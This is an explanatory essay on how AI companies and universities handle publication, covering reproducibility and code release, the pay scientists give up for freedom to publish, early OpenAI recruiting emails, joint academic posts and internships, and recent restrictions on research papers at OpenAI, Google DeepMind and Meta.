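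Awards for openness can also put a cautious author at a disadvantage. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, report that after one journal began awarding badges for practices such as sharing data, the share of its papers with public data rose from 3% to 39%. They suggest that machine learning conferences give a reproducibility award alongside the best-paper award. A researcher who withholds her code for safety reasons would have little chance of winning it. Organisers could avoid this by also recognising papers after independent reviewers have run the code in confidence.

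The evidence on citations is mixed. Raff found in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) that machine learning papers with reproducible results tended to be cited more, and that available code was also associated with more citations. Giovanni Colavizza and colleagues (2024) studied about 122,000 papers, largely from the life sciences, and found no significant advantage for sharing code. Sharing data in a repository was associated with about 4% more citations, and posting a preprint with about 20% more. These are correlations, and may partly reflect stronger teams sharing more. But they suggest that the student would lose fewer citations by posting her paper promptly without the code than by delaying the paper.

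### Full release or vetted access?

Supporters of full release argue that readers shouldn't have to take an author's word for a result. Code often contains details that the paper leaves out, and a mistake in one of them can produce a false finding. If a company reports that its new safeguard stops nearly every attack, outsiders who can't run the safeguard have little chance of finding out if the tests were too easy. Coakley and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to withhold code and data, but they want sharing to be the default and want authors who don't share to explain why.

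They also argue that code reveals no further trade secrets when a paper already describes the method well enough to reproduce. This argument is weaker for misuse, because many people who couldn't write an attack program could run one. Withholding code stops those people, at least for now. Hugging Face's *Instructions & Tutorial for Authors* (2026) invites people to have AI agents reproduce papers from ICML 2026 and publish a log of each attempt. As agents get better at reproducing papers, authors who want to prevent misuse will have to be more careful about what their papers explain.

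Vetted access lets selected people check a result while keeping the model from most people who might misuse it. The author can send them the files or let them use the model on her own computers. Sending the files allows closer inspection, but one careless recipient can leak them. If she hosts the model, she keeps the weights, but users can't examine how it works inside or confirm how she trained it. She can also widen access over time, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-2 in stages.

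The main difficulty with restricted access is deciding who gets it. A well-known professor can easily show that he is a genuine researcher, while a student at an obscure university may wait weeks for an answer. An author who chooses who checks her work can also avoid the people most likely to find fault, so the checks would be more credible if someone independent decided who got access.

Full release is better for most papers because the files pose little danger and vetting the people who request them takes time. Limiting access to vetted people makes more sense for a working attack or a model with a high risk of misuse. A student who left her code out of her paper but gave it to her reviewers would still have a paper to show employers, provided the reviewers accepted a confidential check in place of a full public method.

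## Why did companies promise researchers freedom to publish?

A company that lets its scientists publish gives useful knowledge to its competitors, but it also finds hiring easier. Many scientists will accept a lower salary for a job in which they can publish. Economists call this gap in pay a compensating wage difference. It is the pay a worker gives up to get a job feature she values, or the extra pay she demands to go without it. For the same reason, night work usually pays more than the same work by day.

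### What does the freedom to publish cost a scientist?

Ordinary salary figures can't be used to tell whether scientists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom to publish, because the best scientists tend to get both high pay and that freedom. In "Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?" (2004), the economist Scott Stern therefore compared different job offers made to the same person, using a survey of biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral post. According to Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, his main sample was 164 offers to 66 people. For each offer he recorded the salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it rewarded them for publishing, and whether the recruit could continue her own projects.

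Stern found that when the same person had several job offers, those with more scientific freedom paid less. Economists who cite his study usually put the discount at about a fifth to a quarter of salary. The discount remained when Stern left out university jobs. But when he compared offers without taking account of who received them, the jobs with more freedom seemed to pay more.

Stern's model explains the reversal. A scientist of ability γ earns

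w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ)S

where S is 1 if the employer allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't. β₀ is what each unit of ability is worth to a secretive employer, and βₛ is the extra it is worth to one that takes part in open science. The scientist receives a share φ of that extra. αₛ is the value she puts on publishing, which rises with her ability because science gives most of its rewards to the best.

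Suppose, with invented numbers, that β₀ is $100,000, βₛ is $20,000, φ is one half and αₛ is $30,000. A scientist of ability 1 earns $100,000 if she can't publish and $80,000 if she can. A scientist of ability 1.5 earns $150,000 if she can't publish and $120,000 if she can. If the abler scientist joins a company that allows publishing and the other joins one that doesn't, the company that allows publishing pays $20,000 more, even though its scientist took a 20% pay cut to publish.

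The method assumes that nothing else about the jobs varies with the freedom to publish. If open companies also offer shorter hours, part of their lower pay is due to the hours. The sample of 66 biologists is also small. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) compared academic with industrial scientists and found that the pay gap shrank from 28% to 13% after allowing for differences between the people who choose each sector. Those differences therefore accounted for about half of the raw gap.

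### Not everyone wants to publish

The amount of pay scientists would give up to be able to publish varies widely around the average. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach studied how more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates weighed jobs that allowed publishing against better-paid jobs that didn't. In related work, they asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary each would accept from companies that differed only in their publishing policies. Some would give up publishing for no extra pay, and a few seemed to consider it a burden.

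A company that wants secrecy can save money by hiring people who don't care about publishing. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who prefer industry already have a weaker taste for science than those who want to stay in universities. But more capable life scientists demanded more money to give up publishing, so a company that hires only people who don't care about it may end up with weaker researchers.

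According to *The Price of Silence*, the paper on the life scientists, those who valued papers mainly for their value in the job market asked for less compensation for giving up publication than those who wanted to advance knowledge. Money can replace a career advantage more easily than a contribution to science. But career-minded scientists are not necessarily cheap to employ, since one who accepts low pay to build a reputation may later use it to demand a raise or leave.

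These surveys suggest that companies that needed a few of the very best people had more to gain by promising publication than those that needed many competent engineers, though the surveys didn't look at machine learning researchers separately.

### How the AI labs recruited

In the early 2010s few people knew how to train large neural networks, and most of them worked in universities. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, appealed to them by offering the long-term research of a university with the pace of a start-up. Its scientists published at conferences and in *Nature*, and kept doing so after Google bought the company in January 2014.

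Facebook opened its AI lab in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, who kept his professorship at New York University. LeCun has long argued in interviews that the best scientists won't join a lab that keeps their work secret, and that people do better research when they have to defend it in public.

Apple, which was known for secrecy, was slower to let its AI researchers publish, and they rarely did so before December 2016. At the NeurIPS conference that month, its new director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University, announced that they could publish and work with academics. Apple released its first paper the same month, on making computer-generated training images look more realistic. In 2017 it started an online research journal, but the early articles didn't name individual authors, so researchers got little publication credit for them.

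In its launch announcement of December 11, 2015, OpenAI told researchers that they would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". It also promised to share any patents with the world. Three days before the launch, Elon Musk, who co-founded and helped to fund OpenAI, wrote to his co-founder Sam Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In drafts from the same archive, both men admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and hoped that the goal and structure would matter more.

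On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, OpenAI added $100,000 to every founding salary and asked the staff to promise to ignore counteroffers. OpenAI couldn't set itself apart from DeepMind by publishing, because DeepMind published too.

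In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk a list of what researchers could earn. The table lists some of his figures alongside each employer's attitude to publishing at the time.

| Employer | Yearly pay reported by Brockman | Did its AI researchers commonly publish? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard new offer | $175,000 salary plus $125,000 target bonus | Yes |
| DeepMind, one offer | $250,000 in total | Yes |
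| Google, one employee | $165,000 cash plus $600,000 in stock | Yes |
| Facebook, one employee | $800,000, much of it stock | Yes |
| Apple, typical offer | $550,000 cash, presumably plus stock | No |

Brockman called Apple "a bit desperate" and doubted that anyone good was accepting its offers. That fits the theory, since Apple was secretive and had trouble hiring despite offering far more cash than OpenAI, and ten months later it allowed papers. But Brockman was a rival recruiter repeating what he had heard, and Apple also lacked a well-known research group for recruits to join. Pay differed even more among the employers that did publish. A researcher who left Facebook for OpenAI could give up $500,000 a year without gaining any freedom to publish, so she must have wanted something else, such as OpenAI's mission or its staff.

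### Sutskever's email

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and research director, made the frankest statement about openness and hiring in an email on January 2, 2016. *Steve Jobs and hiring* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the exchange from the exhibits in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. The exchange began when Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warned Elon Musk that open-sourcing AI wouldn't solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Hassabis linked to a blog post called *Should AI Be Open?*, and Musk forwarded the message to OpenAI's other founders.

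Sutskever replied to the post's concern about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. He argued that if this can happen, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to success. He took "Open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he added that sharing everything was "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered the message with "Yup".

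Musk later sued OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) quotes his complaint that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI (2024) replied by publishing the email as evidence that Musk had always known the mission didn't require it to give away the most advanced AI. The main text of its post ends the quotation just before the remark about recruitment, but the full sentence was public, and the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted it on his blog the next day.

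Critics of OpenAI read the remark as an admission that the founders promised openness to attract researchers and meant to withdraw it once they had hired enough of them. At the 2026 trial, where the jury sided with Altman, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that the founding charter had required OpenAI to open-source its technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI answered that it had publicly removed the open-source aim from its founding certificate in 2022 to avoid speeding up its competitors, KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom report.

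The email is good evidence that recruitment was one motive, because Sutskever was writing privately to colleagues and had no reason to make OpenAI look worse than it was. It is weaker evidence that recruitment was the only motive. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker, which said that OpenAI gave its research away because this currently did the most good for the world, but that it might not immediately share a dangerous technology. His answer deserves less weight than Sutskever's email because he was writing for the public, but the two are compatible.

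OpenAI's founders had also planned for withholding work on safety grounds before they hired anyone. In November 2015 Altman proposed in an email that the board should have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and that employment contracts should mention this rule. OpenAI (2024) published that email too, in a later reply to Musk. Recruits with such a clause in their contracts would have known that their freedom to publish had limits, but they could not have learned from the launch announcement that the research director expected openness to end. OpenAI made that expectation public in its April 2018 charter, where it predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

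By then OpenAI was already putting less emphasis on papers. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that "we don't encourage paper writing," two years after OpenAI had promised to encourage it strongly. In the same message he said that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. He was defending his record to a funder, but if he was right, most recruits could accept less emphasis on papers as long as they were free to write them.

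### Recruitment among other motives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers prefer employers that let them publish and speak at conferences, partly because this shows their skill to other researchers and future employers. He thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from being noticed. A company that wants to hire them therefore has a reason to be open even if it doesn't care about scientific progress.

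Bostrom asked whether openness is good for the world, and he worried about its long-term effects. If every developer has the same algorithms, the race to build very advanced AI becomes closer. A leader that needs six more months to make its system safe might then lose its lead if it takes that time. A lab that publishes to attract recruits benefits from hiring them, but everyone shares this risk.

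Companies had several other reasons to publish, and most would have remained even if researchers had been indifferent to papers:

- **Absorbing outside ideas:** a company that does original research is better at understanding and using other people's. Scientists who publish also hear about new work early, because they belong to the community that produces it.
- **Checking quality:** managers can compare in-house research with outside standards when reviewers judge it.
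- **Reputation:** impressive results bring prestige, which also helps with investors and customers.
- **Setting standards:** Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all released free software for building machine learning systems. Students who learn a company's tools arrive already trained if it hires them, and outsiders help to improve the tools.
- **Selling something else:** a company can profit from an idea that anyone may copy if the idea makes its other products more valuable.

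Because of the last reason, Google had less to lose from openness than OpenAI did. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that Google could copy a published advance almost immediately and apply it on a far larger scale. He suggested that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by continuing to publish. He also noted that Google had submitted 83 papers to that year's ICLR conference, while the leading universities had submitted 20 to 30 each.

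A company can also release its work to hurt competitors. In an October 2022 email that Willison (2026) quotes from the trial, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money.

Recruitment doesn't explain all corporate openness, and it explains some kinds better than others. Researchers bargain for the right to publish conference papers because a signed paper benefits its author more than a free software tool does, since the tool attracts users whether or not its authors are named.

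### Must rivals match an open lab?

Once some labs let researchers publish, the others have to allow it too, pay more, or hire people who don't mind secrecy. As an invented example, suppose a researcher values publishing at $60,000 a year, and her employer would lose $20,000 a year by letting competitors read her papers. A secretive lab has to pay her $60,000 a year more than an otherwise equally attractive open lab would. If it let her publish, it would save that $60,000 and lose $20,000, a net gain of $40,000 a year.

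If every lab reasons this way, they all publish and none gains a hiring advantage over the others. Each still loses some secrets, but a lab that stopped publishing alone would have to raise its pay or lose staff. If all the labs stopped together, this pressure would ease, but they would still need to offer some of the extra pay to compete with universities, which let people publish.

Companies are under less pressure to allow publication when researchers differ in how much they value it, as Sauermann and Roach found they do. A secretive lab can then fill many posts with people who ask for little or no compensation for not publishing. It can't do this if it needs nearly everyone with a rare skill, which is how OpenAI's founders saw their position in 2016. Sutskever thought that progress depended on powerful ideas from "top people", and Musk told Brockman to pay whatever it took to get them.

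Several changes could free a lab from having to match its rivals:

- **Secrets become more valuable.** At $60,000 each, a lab with 100 researchers would pay $6 million a year for their silence. That is a lot for a lab with no income. But if it sells $1 billion of products a year and publishing would cost it 1% of those sales, it loses $10 million by staying open.
- **Rivals close too.** A researcher can't use the threat of moving to an open lab if none is hiring.
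- **Papers matter less for careers.** If employers start to judge people by the systems they have worked on, a researcher can show her skill without publishing, at least to those who know what she did.
- **The lab has something else that researchers want.** In June 2017 Sutskever wrote that academic groups had once been able to compete with Google, but that experiments had since become possible that were 100 times larger than a single machine could run. A scientist who wants to run such experiments may accept secrecy in return for the computers.

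The economists Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein reached a related conclusion in 2008. In their model, which Williams summarises, scientists demand extra pay to give up control over how they work, so early research is cheaper in universities. Companies gain more from directing the work as it gets closer to a product. Research should move into a company sooner if the product is more valuable or the scientists mind losing control less. The model concerns the choice of research methods, but the same trade-off applies to publishing. It predicts that a lab will stop offering its scientists freedom in return for their goodwill when a valuable product is near, which is also when Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open.

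Bostrom noted that a lab could start out open and switch to secrecy later, avoiding most of the long-term danger of openness. But he pointed out that a lab that can reverse its openness has not committed to sharing the benefits of advanced AI. The promise to let researchers publish had the same weakness. A researcher who took a large pay cut in 2016 so that she could publish for the next ten years was relying on managers who could change the policy after two, unless her contract prevented them.

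## How do joint university posts and internships keep company research public?

Company researchers who also belong to a university are better placed than other staff to hold the company to its promise to publish, because they need papers for reasons the company doesn't control. Many of them came to the AI labs through dual affiliations or research internships. In a dual affiliation, a professor holds posts at a university and a company and divides the week between them. In a research internship, a doctoral student works at a company for some months, usually hoping to leave with a paper.

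Patel, Rexford and colleagues interviewed senior people in universities, companies and government about these arrangements for *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019). Professors had commonly consulted for a company one day a week and in the summer. By 2019 many split the week evenly between university and company or spent four days at the company, sometimes with no end date, partly because important problems now needed more computing power than universities had. A single training run for a large language model on rented machines already cost tens of thousands of dollars.

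Students' ties to companies were growing too. Internships had usually lasted three months, but some students now stayed on as contractors, and some companies provided a second thesis supervisor.

### Facebook's dual affiliations

Facebook (2018) described dual affiliation as common across its AI lab. Joelle Pineau, for example, split her time between the lab and McGill University, and Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra did the same with Georgia Tech. Facebook said its part-time professors could keep teaching, supervising students and "publishing papers regularly". It also gave their universities millions of dollars and raised the number of doctoral students at its Paris lab from 15 to 40 under CIFRE, a French scheme in which a company employs a student during the doctorate.

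Yann LeCun, the lab's founder, defended the model against the charge that it drained universities. He told reporters that Facebook hired only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive about IP" (intellectual property), GeekWire reported. He also argued that Facebook needed universities to keep teaching because their students were its future recruits. It would be stupid to "kill the pipeline", he said, according to Fortune (2018).

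Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* describes a blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", in which the Berkeley professor Ben Recht and two other computer scientists argued that dual affiliation harms students and hobbles research. LeCun spent 80% of his time at Facebook, but Oren Etzioni, who ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, suggested an even split. Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington called companies' recruitment of top professors a tragedy of the commons, because each company gains by hiring one but all of them lose if nobody trains the next generation.

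LeCun's limit of one or two people per university doesn't solve that problem, because it applies only to Facebook. By January 2024, 19 of the 75 tenure-track professors in Washington's computer science school also worked for companies such as Google Cloud, Meta (formerly Facebook) and NVIDIA. The figure is from *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024) by UIDP, an association of universities and companies. If each of the 19 spent between a third and half of the week away, the school lost the equivalent of about six to ten full-time professors.

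Without joint posts, the University of Washington might have lost some professors altogether. "Having half a faculty member is better than having zero," Lazowska told UIDP. Washington lets professors take up to 33% leave indefinitely, or up to 50% for four years, and reviews each case annually. After four years at 50%, a professor must cut the leave to 33% or give up half the university post.

The effect on independence is harder to measure. Patel and colleagues heard of students who complained that their supervisor spent less time with them because they wouldn't work on his company's problems. Patel and colleagues also warned that a professor may find it hard to judge a competitor's work fairly. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who had joined Facebook's lab, told Axios that researchers there chose their own topics and could publish results that reflected badly on the company. Both accounts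 rest on what a few people said, and Malik was speaking about his own employer.

### Why companies let them publish

A doctoral student often needs papers to graduate and nearly always needs them to find a job. A 24-week internship takes up about a tenth of a five-year doctorate, and if the company keeps the result secret, she can't put that work in her thesis. A professor who spends four days a week at a company has the same problem. If none of that work is made public, he has one day a week left for the papers that his university and funders will judge.

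Companies want to recruit both students and professors. An internship lets a company watch a student work before offering her a permanent job, and a well-known professor attracts other researchers and knows which students are good. Students ask former interns whether their papers were published, so a lab that regularly blocked papers would soon find it harder to attract interns with other offers.

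Joint posts and internships do more to keep papers by interns and part-time professors public than to keep the whole lab open. A company can give interns projects that it doesn't mind publishing and leave its most valuable work to permanent staff. If a student already has enough papers, it can also offer her a job to make up for not publishing her work.

The same need for papers also makes it harder to withhold research for safety reasons. Suppose the student discovered the chatbot attack during an internship. If the company asks her to wait six months to publish while it fixes its chatbot, she has as much reason to resist as if it wanted to keep the method from competitors.

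### Who owns the work?

The owner of an unpublished method can usually require people who learned it at work to keep it secret. UIDP's *Sample Waiver Letter* (2021) is a model agreement for professors employed by both a university and a company. The university gives up any claim to what the professor creates while working for the company or using its resources, and the company gives up any claim to what the professor creates at the university. Both waivers cover code, algorithms and trade secrets. The professor's contract with the company stays in force, including any confidentiality terms.

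Universities have their own rules for work done in a university role. The table combines UIDP's letter, the University of Washington's rules on inventions and on student work, and the University of Nebraska's publication policy. The last column assumes that no other contract applies.

| Where the work was done | Usual owner | Who can hold up publication? |
|---|---|---|
| At the company, by a professor or an intern | The company | The company, through the employment contract |
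| At the university, with a company's sponsorship | The university, at Washington | The sponsor, for a reasonable time, at Nebraska |
| At the university, by a student it pays to do research | The university, at Washington | Mainly the student's supervisor and co-authors |
| By a student alone, outside any job or funded project | The student, at Washington | Nobody else |

The University of Nebraska accepts reasonable delays in publication so that a sponsor can seek a patent. In special circumstances, a researcher can also waive the right to publish for a fixed period. The University of California's policy *Special Services to Individuals and Organizations* (1958) is stricter. It reserves the university's right to publish research its staff do for outsiders, so a client can't buy secrecy just by paying for the work.

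If a student finds an attack on a chatbot while interning at a company, the company can stop her from publishing it. If she finds it in her university laboratory without company money, the chatbot company can ask her to wait but has no contract that requires her to.

### When company rules reach into the university

That division works only if ideas from one job stay out of the other. Suppose a professor learns at the company that a certain training method works well, and one of his students then proposes to try it. He can't tell her what he knows without breaking his confidentiality agreement. If he says nothing and she publishes, the company may suspect him of leaking its method. His safest course is to steer her toward another topic, but then the company's secrecy has shaped a university project even though no one at the company has read a paper.

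Contracts can also give companies rights to university work. The University of Washington's *Aligning your UW role with your startup founder role* warns staff that the intellectual property clauses in most outside contracts are very broad and "can inadvertently cover UW work". The university offers staff a protective paragraph to add to these contracts. Patel and colleagues found that professors signed employee contracts with non-disclosure and non-compete terms even when they worked for the company only one day a week. Some universities gave the company an automatic free licence to whatever the professor produced on campus. Others kept the professor's company and university topics separate or put everything in the public domain.

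Students may not know about these terms when they choose a supervisor. Patel and colleagues wanted professors to tell recruits if a company had first rights to the laboratory's results, but they found that some contracts restricted what professors could disclose. Washington assigns an additional faculty adviser to students who work with a professor on his company research, so they have someone else to turn to.

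Co-authorship can extend a company's control to researchers it doesn't employ. If a company must approve every paper its employees sign, one part-time employee among five authors makes the other four wait for approval. They could publish without him only by leaving out his contribution and denying him credit for it.

Research funding can bring similar conditions. Joan Donovan, who studies disinformation on social media, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Facebook's research contracts contained "kill clauses or veto clauses" that let it read work before publication and object on privacy grounds, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. She said Facebook could treat its trade secrets as a privacy matter. Donovan is a critic of the company, and her allegation was about studies of its social media products, where it has more to hide than in a typical machine learning paper.

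### What joint papers show

Researchers have tried to measure these ties by counting papers with both academic and company authors. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) took authors' affiliations directly from 20,549 papers published at the AAAI and IJCAI conferences between 2010 and 2023. They matched most institutions to a public registry that labels companies. For the rest, they used keywords, web searches and a trained classifier, then checked by hand wherever the three methods disagreed. They counted a paper as joint if it listed at least one company and one other institution.

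Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined papers on natural language processing. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used a language model to classify the affiliations on AI preprints.

| Study | Papers | Joint share | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamauchi and Katsurai | 20,549 at AAAI and IJCAI, 2010–2023 | 9% | Rose from about 2018, peaked around 2020–2021, then fell |
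| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 on language processing, 2000–2024 | 25% | Papers with any company author peaked at 36% in 2022 and were still above a third in 2024 |
| Maganur and Kejriwal | 127,065 AI preprints on arXiv, 2021–2025 | At least 19% | Fell from 20% to 17%, before allowing for unknown affiliations |

The fall in the last row may not be real. Maganur and Kejriwal couldn't classify 32% of the preprints from 2021 or 37% of those from 2025. They checked 50 of the unclassified papers from each year by hand and found that about 20% were joint in 2021 and 30% in 2025. Applying those rates to all the unclassified papers puts the overall joint share at about 26% in 2021 and 28% in 2025, but with such small samples the difference could easily be chance.

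Maganur and Kejriwal also compared the number of joint papers with what they would expect if authors teamed up at random. If a share a of all authors are academics and the rest work for companies, a random team of k authors is mixed with probability

P(k) = 1 − aᵏ − (1 − a)ᵏ

As a hypothetical example, if 80% of researchers were academics and teams of five formed at random, about 67% of papers would have both academic and company authors. If the real share were 27%, the index would be 27/67, or 0.4. The study's index was well below 1 in every subfield it examined. But people mostly write with nearby colleagues, so the index would likely be low even if companies put no obstacles in the way of joint work.

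Yamauchi and Katsurai found that in most years about 80% of joint papers had an academic first author. Some of these first authors may be interns who listed their university, so the projects didn't necessarily begin at universities. The two researchers also trained a language model to distinguish abstracts of joint papers from those of papers with no company authors. It was right only 61% of the time on a balanced sample, compared with 49% for guessing. This fits Coakley and colleagues' suggestion that the industry papers still reaching conferences resemble academic research.

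Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba each had more than 500 joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI, while Meta had 98 and Google 57. These counts are weak evidence about the American frontier labs because their researchers publish more often at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

A shared byline is also a poor measure of a company's influence. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) points out that a single professor with a dual affiliation can cause a mainly academic paper to be counted as a company paper. Affiliations don't show who funded a paper. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded 11% of papers at top AI conferences in 2020 and 9% in 2022.

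Nobody can count the joint papers that companies have stopped, but researchers could ask former interns how many of their finished projects were never published, and why.

### Which labs still promise publication?

In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all ran programmes for outside or early-career researchers, but they differed in what they offered. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* places students in a Google office for 12 to 24 weeks. An advertisement for the 2026 programme describes "academic collaborations" on projects that match Google's priorities and lists published papers among the qualifications. Google DeepMind also prefers applicants with publications for its internships in Paris and Grenoble. The company still recruits people who publish, but its interns aren't guaranteed a paper.

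Anthropic and OpenAI make publication an explicit aim for safety research. When Anthropic announced its fellowship in 2024, it wanted every fellow to be first or joint first author of a safety paper by the end. Fellows now work for four months on topics such as AI security and the inner workings of models, and Anthropic still aims for "public outputs, like a paper". More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published their fellowship work, and over 35% later joined the company full time. The share who have published may rise as recent fellows finish their papers.

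In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

Neither company has to reveal many secrets to keep this promise. OpenAI's fellows get no access to its internal systems. In its call for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said fellows would mainly use open models and other tools available to outsiders. Safety papers also improve a lab's reputation and seldom help competitors build a better product. An intern who works on a company's own models learns much more that the company would want to protect.

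Safety research can still be dangerous to publish. Anthropic's fellows built AI agents that found flaws worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. Anthropic presents this as proof that AI can now carry out profitable attacks by itself, and that information is useful to both defenders and thieves. OpenAI's priorities include "high-severity misuse domains". A fellow who finds a dangerous method in the third month has little time to start a safer project. She may also need the paper more than most researchers do, since neither company requires applicants to have published before.

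## What became of the promise once labs sold products?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have tightened control over their researchers' papers since language models became important products. All three still publish a great deal, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind no longer explain how they build their best models.

### OpenAI's Charter and the GPT-4 report

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and it gave no other reason, such as competition. It still published most of its research at the time, and it expected sharing work on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

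Two years later OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3. The company's paper on GPT-3 still gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters (weights), and listed the main sources of training text. OpenAI stopped sharing such details in March 2023, when its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the new model's size, hardware, computing power, training method and how the company assembled the data. The report cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Readers learn only that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data and then adjusted it using human feedback.

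The report is much more open about what GPT-4 can do. It gives the model's scores on dozens of exams, including a bar exam, where GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of human candidates, and a programming contest, where it ranked in the bottom 5%. It also describes weaknesses, such as a tendency to invent facts.

One result in the report shows how a company can publish a finding without the details a competitor would want. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

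L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the loss, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. The constants a and b determine how quickly the rest shrinks. The forecast was very accurate, even though the smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The graph gives computing power only as a fraction of what GPT-4 used, so it showed readers, including rivals, that such forecasts are possible without revealing the actual amount.

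Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was clearer than the report about which reason mattered more. He told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He expected safety to become an important reason later, when models could easily do great harm. OpenAI did publish less, as it had predicted in 2018, but it hadn't given competition as a reason then.

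In April 2026 OpenAI issued five new principles, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role* calls the company's most prominent statement of intent since the Charter. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to be open about changes to the principles but doesn't mention publishing research.

### Google DeepMind after the merger

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, as it tried to catch up with OpenAI. Former employees told Sifted that it was unclear what the merger would mean for research far from commercial use. Teams working on Gemini, Google's main commercial model, later had more access to resources than research teams, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

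On April 1, 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, as The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes. They described these changes:

- **Embargo:** strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and the like, had to wait six months.
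- **Vetting:** researchers faced a tougher review and more bureaucracy, and often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should come out.
- **Unflattering results:** managers held back work that made Gemini look worse than its competitors.
- **Rivals' flaws:** managers also blocked some work on weaknesses in other companies' models, because publishing it might look hostile.

Openness had hurt Google. Its researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT models. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* recounts a newspaper's interviews, in which one DeepMind researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing such a paper now.

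DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. *Shifting Tides*, a summary of the Financial Times article on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, adds that DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that, under its rules, researchers learn early on whether they can expect to publish. Early notice can help a scientist whose project is too sensitive to publish, because she can choose another before she has spent a year on it.

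Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, has since confirmed the main motive for withholding research. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that companies can't share some things as openly as before because "there's so much commercial pressure." He called this a shame but understandable.

### Meta and Anthropic

Meta introduced an additional review for papers from its research lab FAIR in autumn 2025. Six people told The Information that some of the lab's members saw this as a new limit on their freedom to share work. Meta was also pushing the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Yann LeCun, who had founded the lab and long argued that good scientists won't work in secret, considered stepping down as its chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly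 clashed with the company over new publication rules* attributes this partly to Meta appointing another chief scientist at its superintelligence group.

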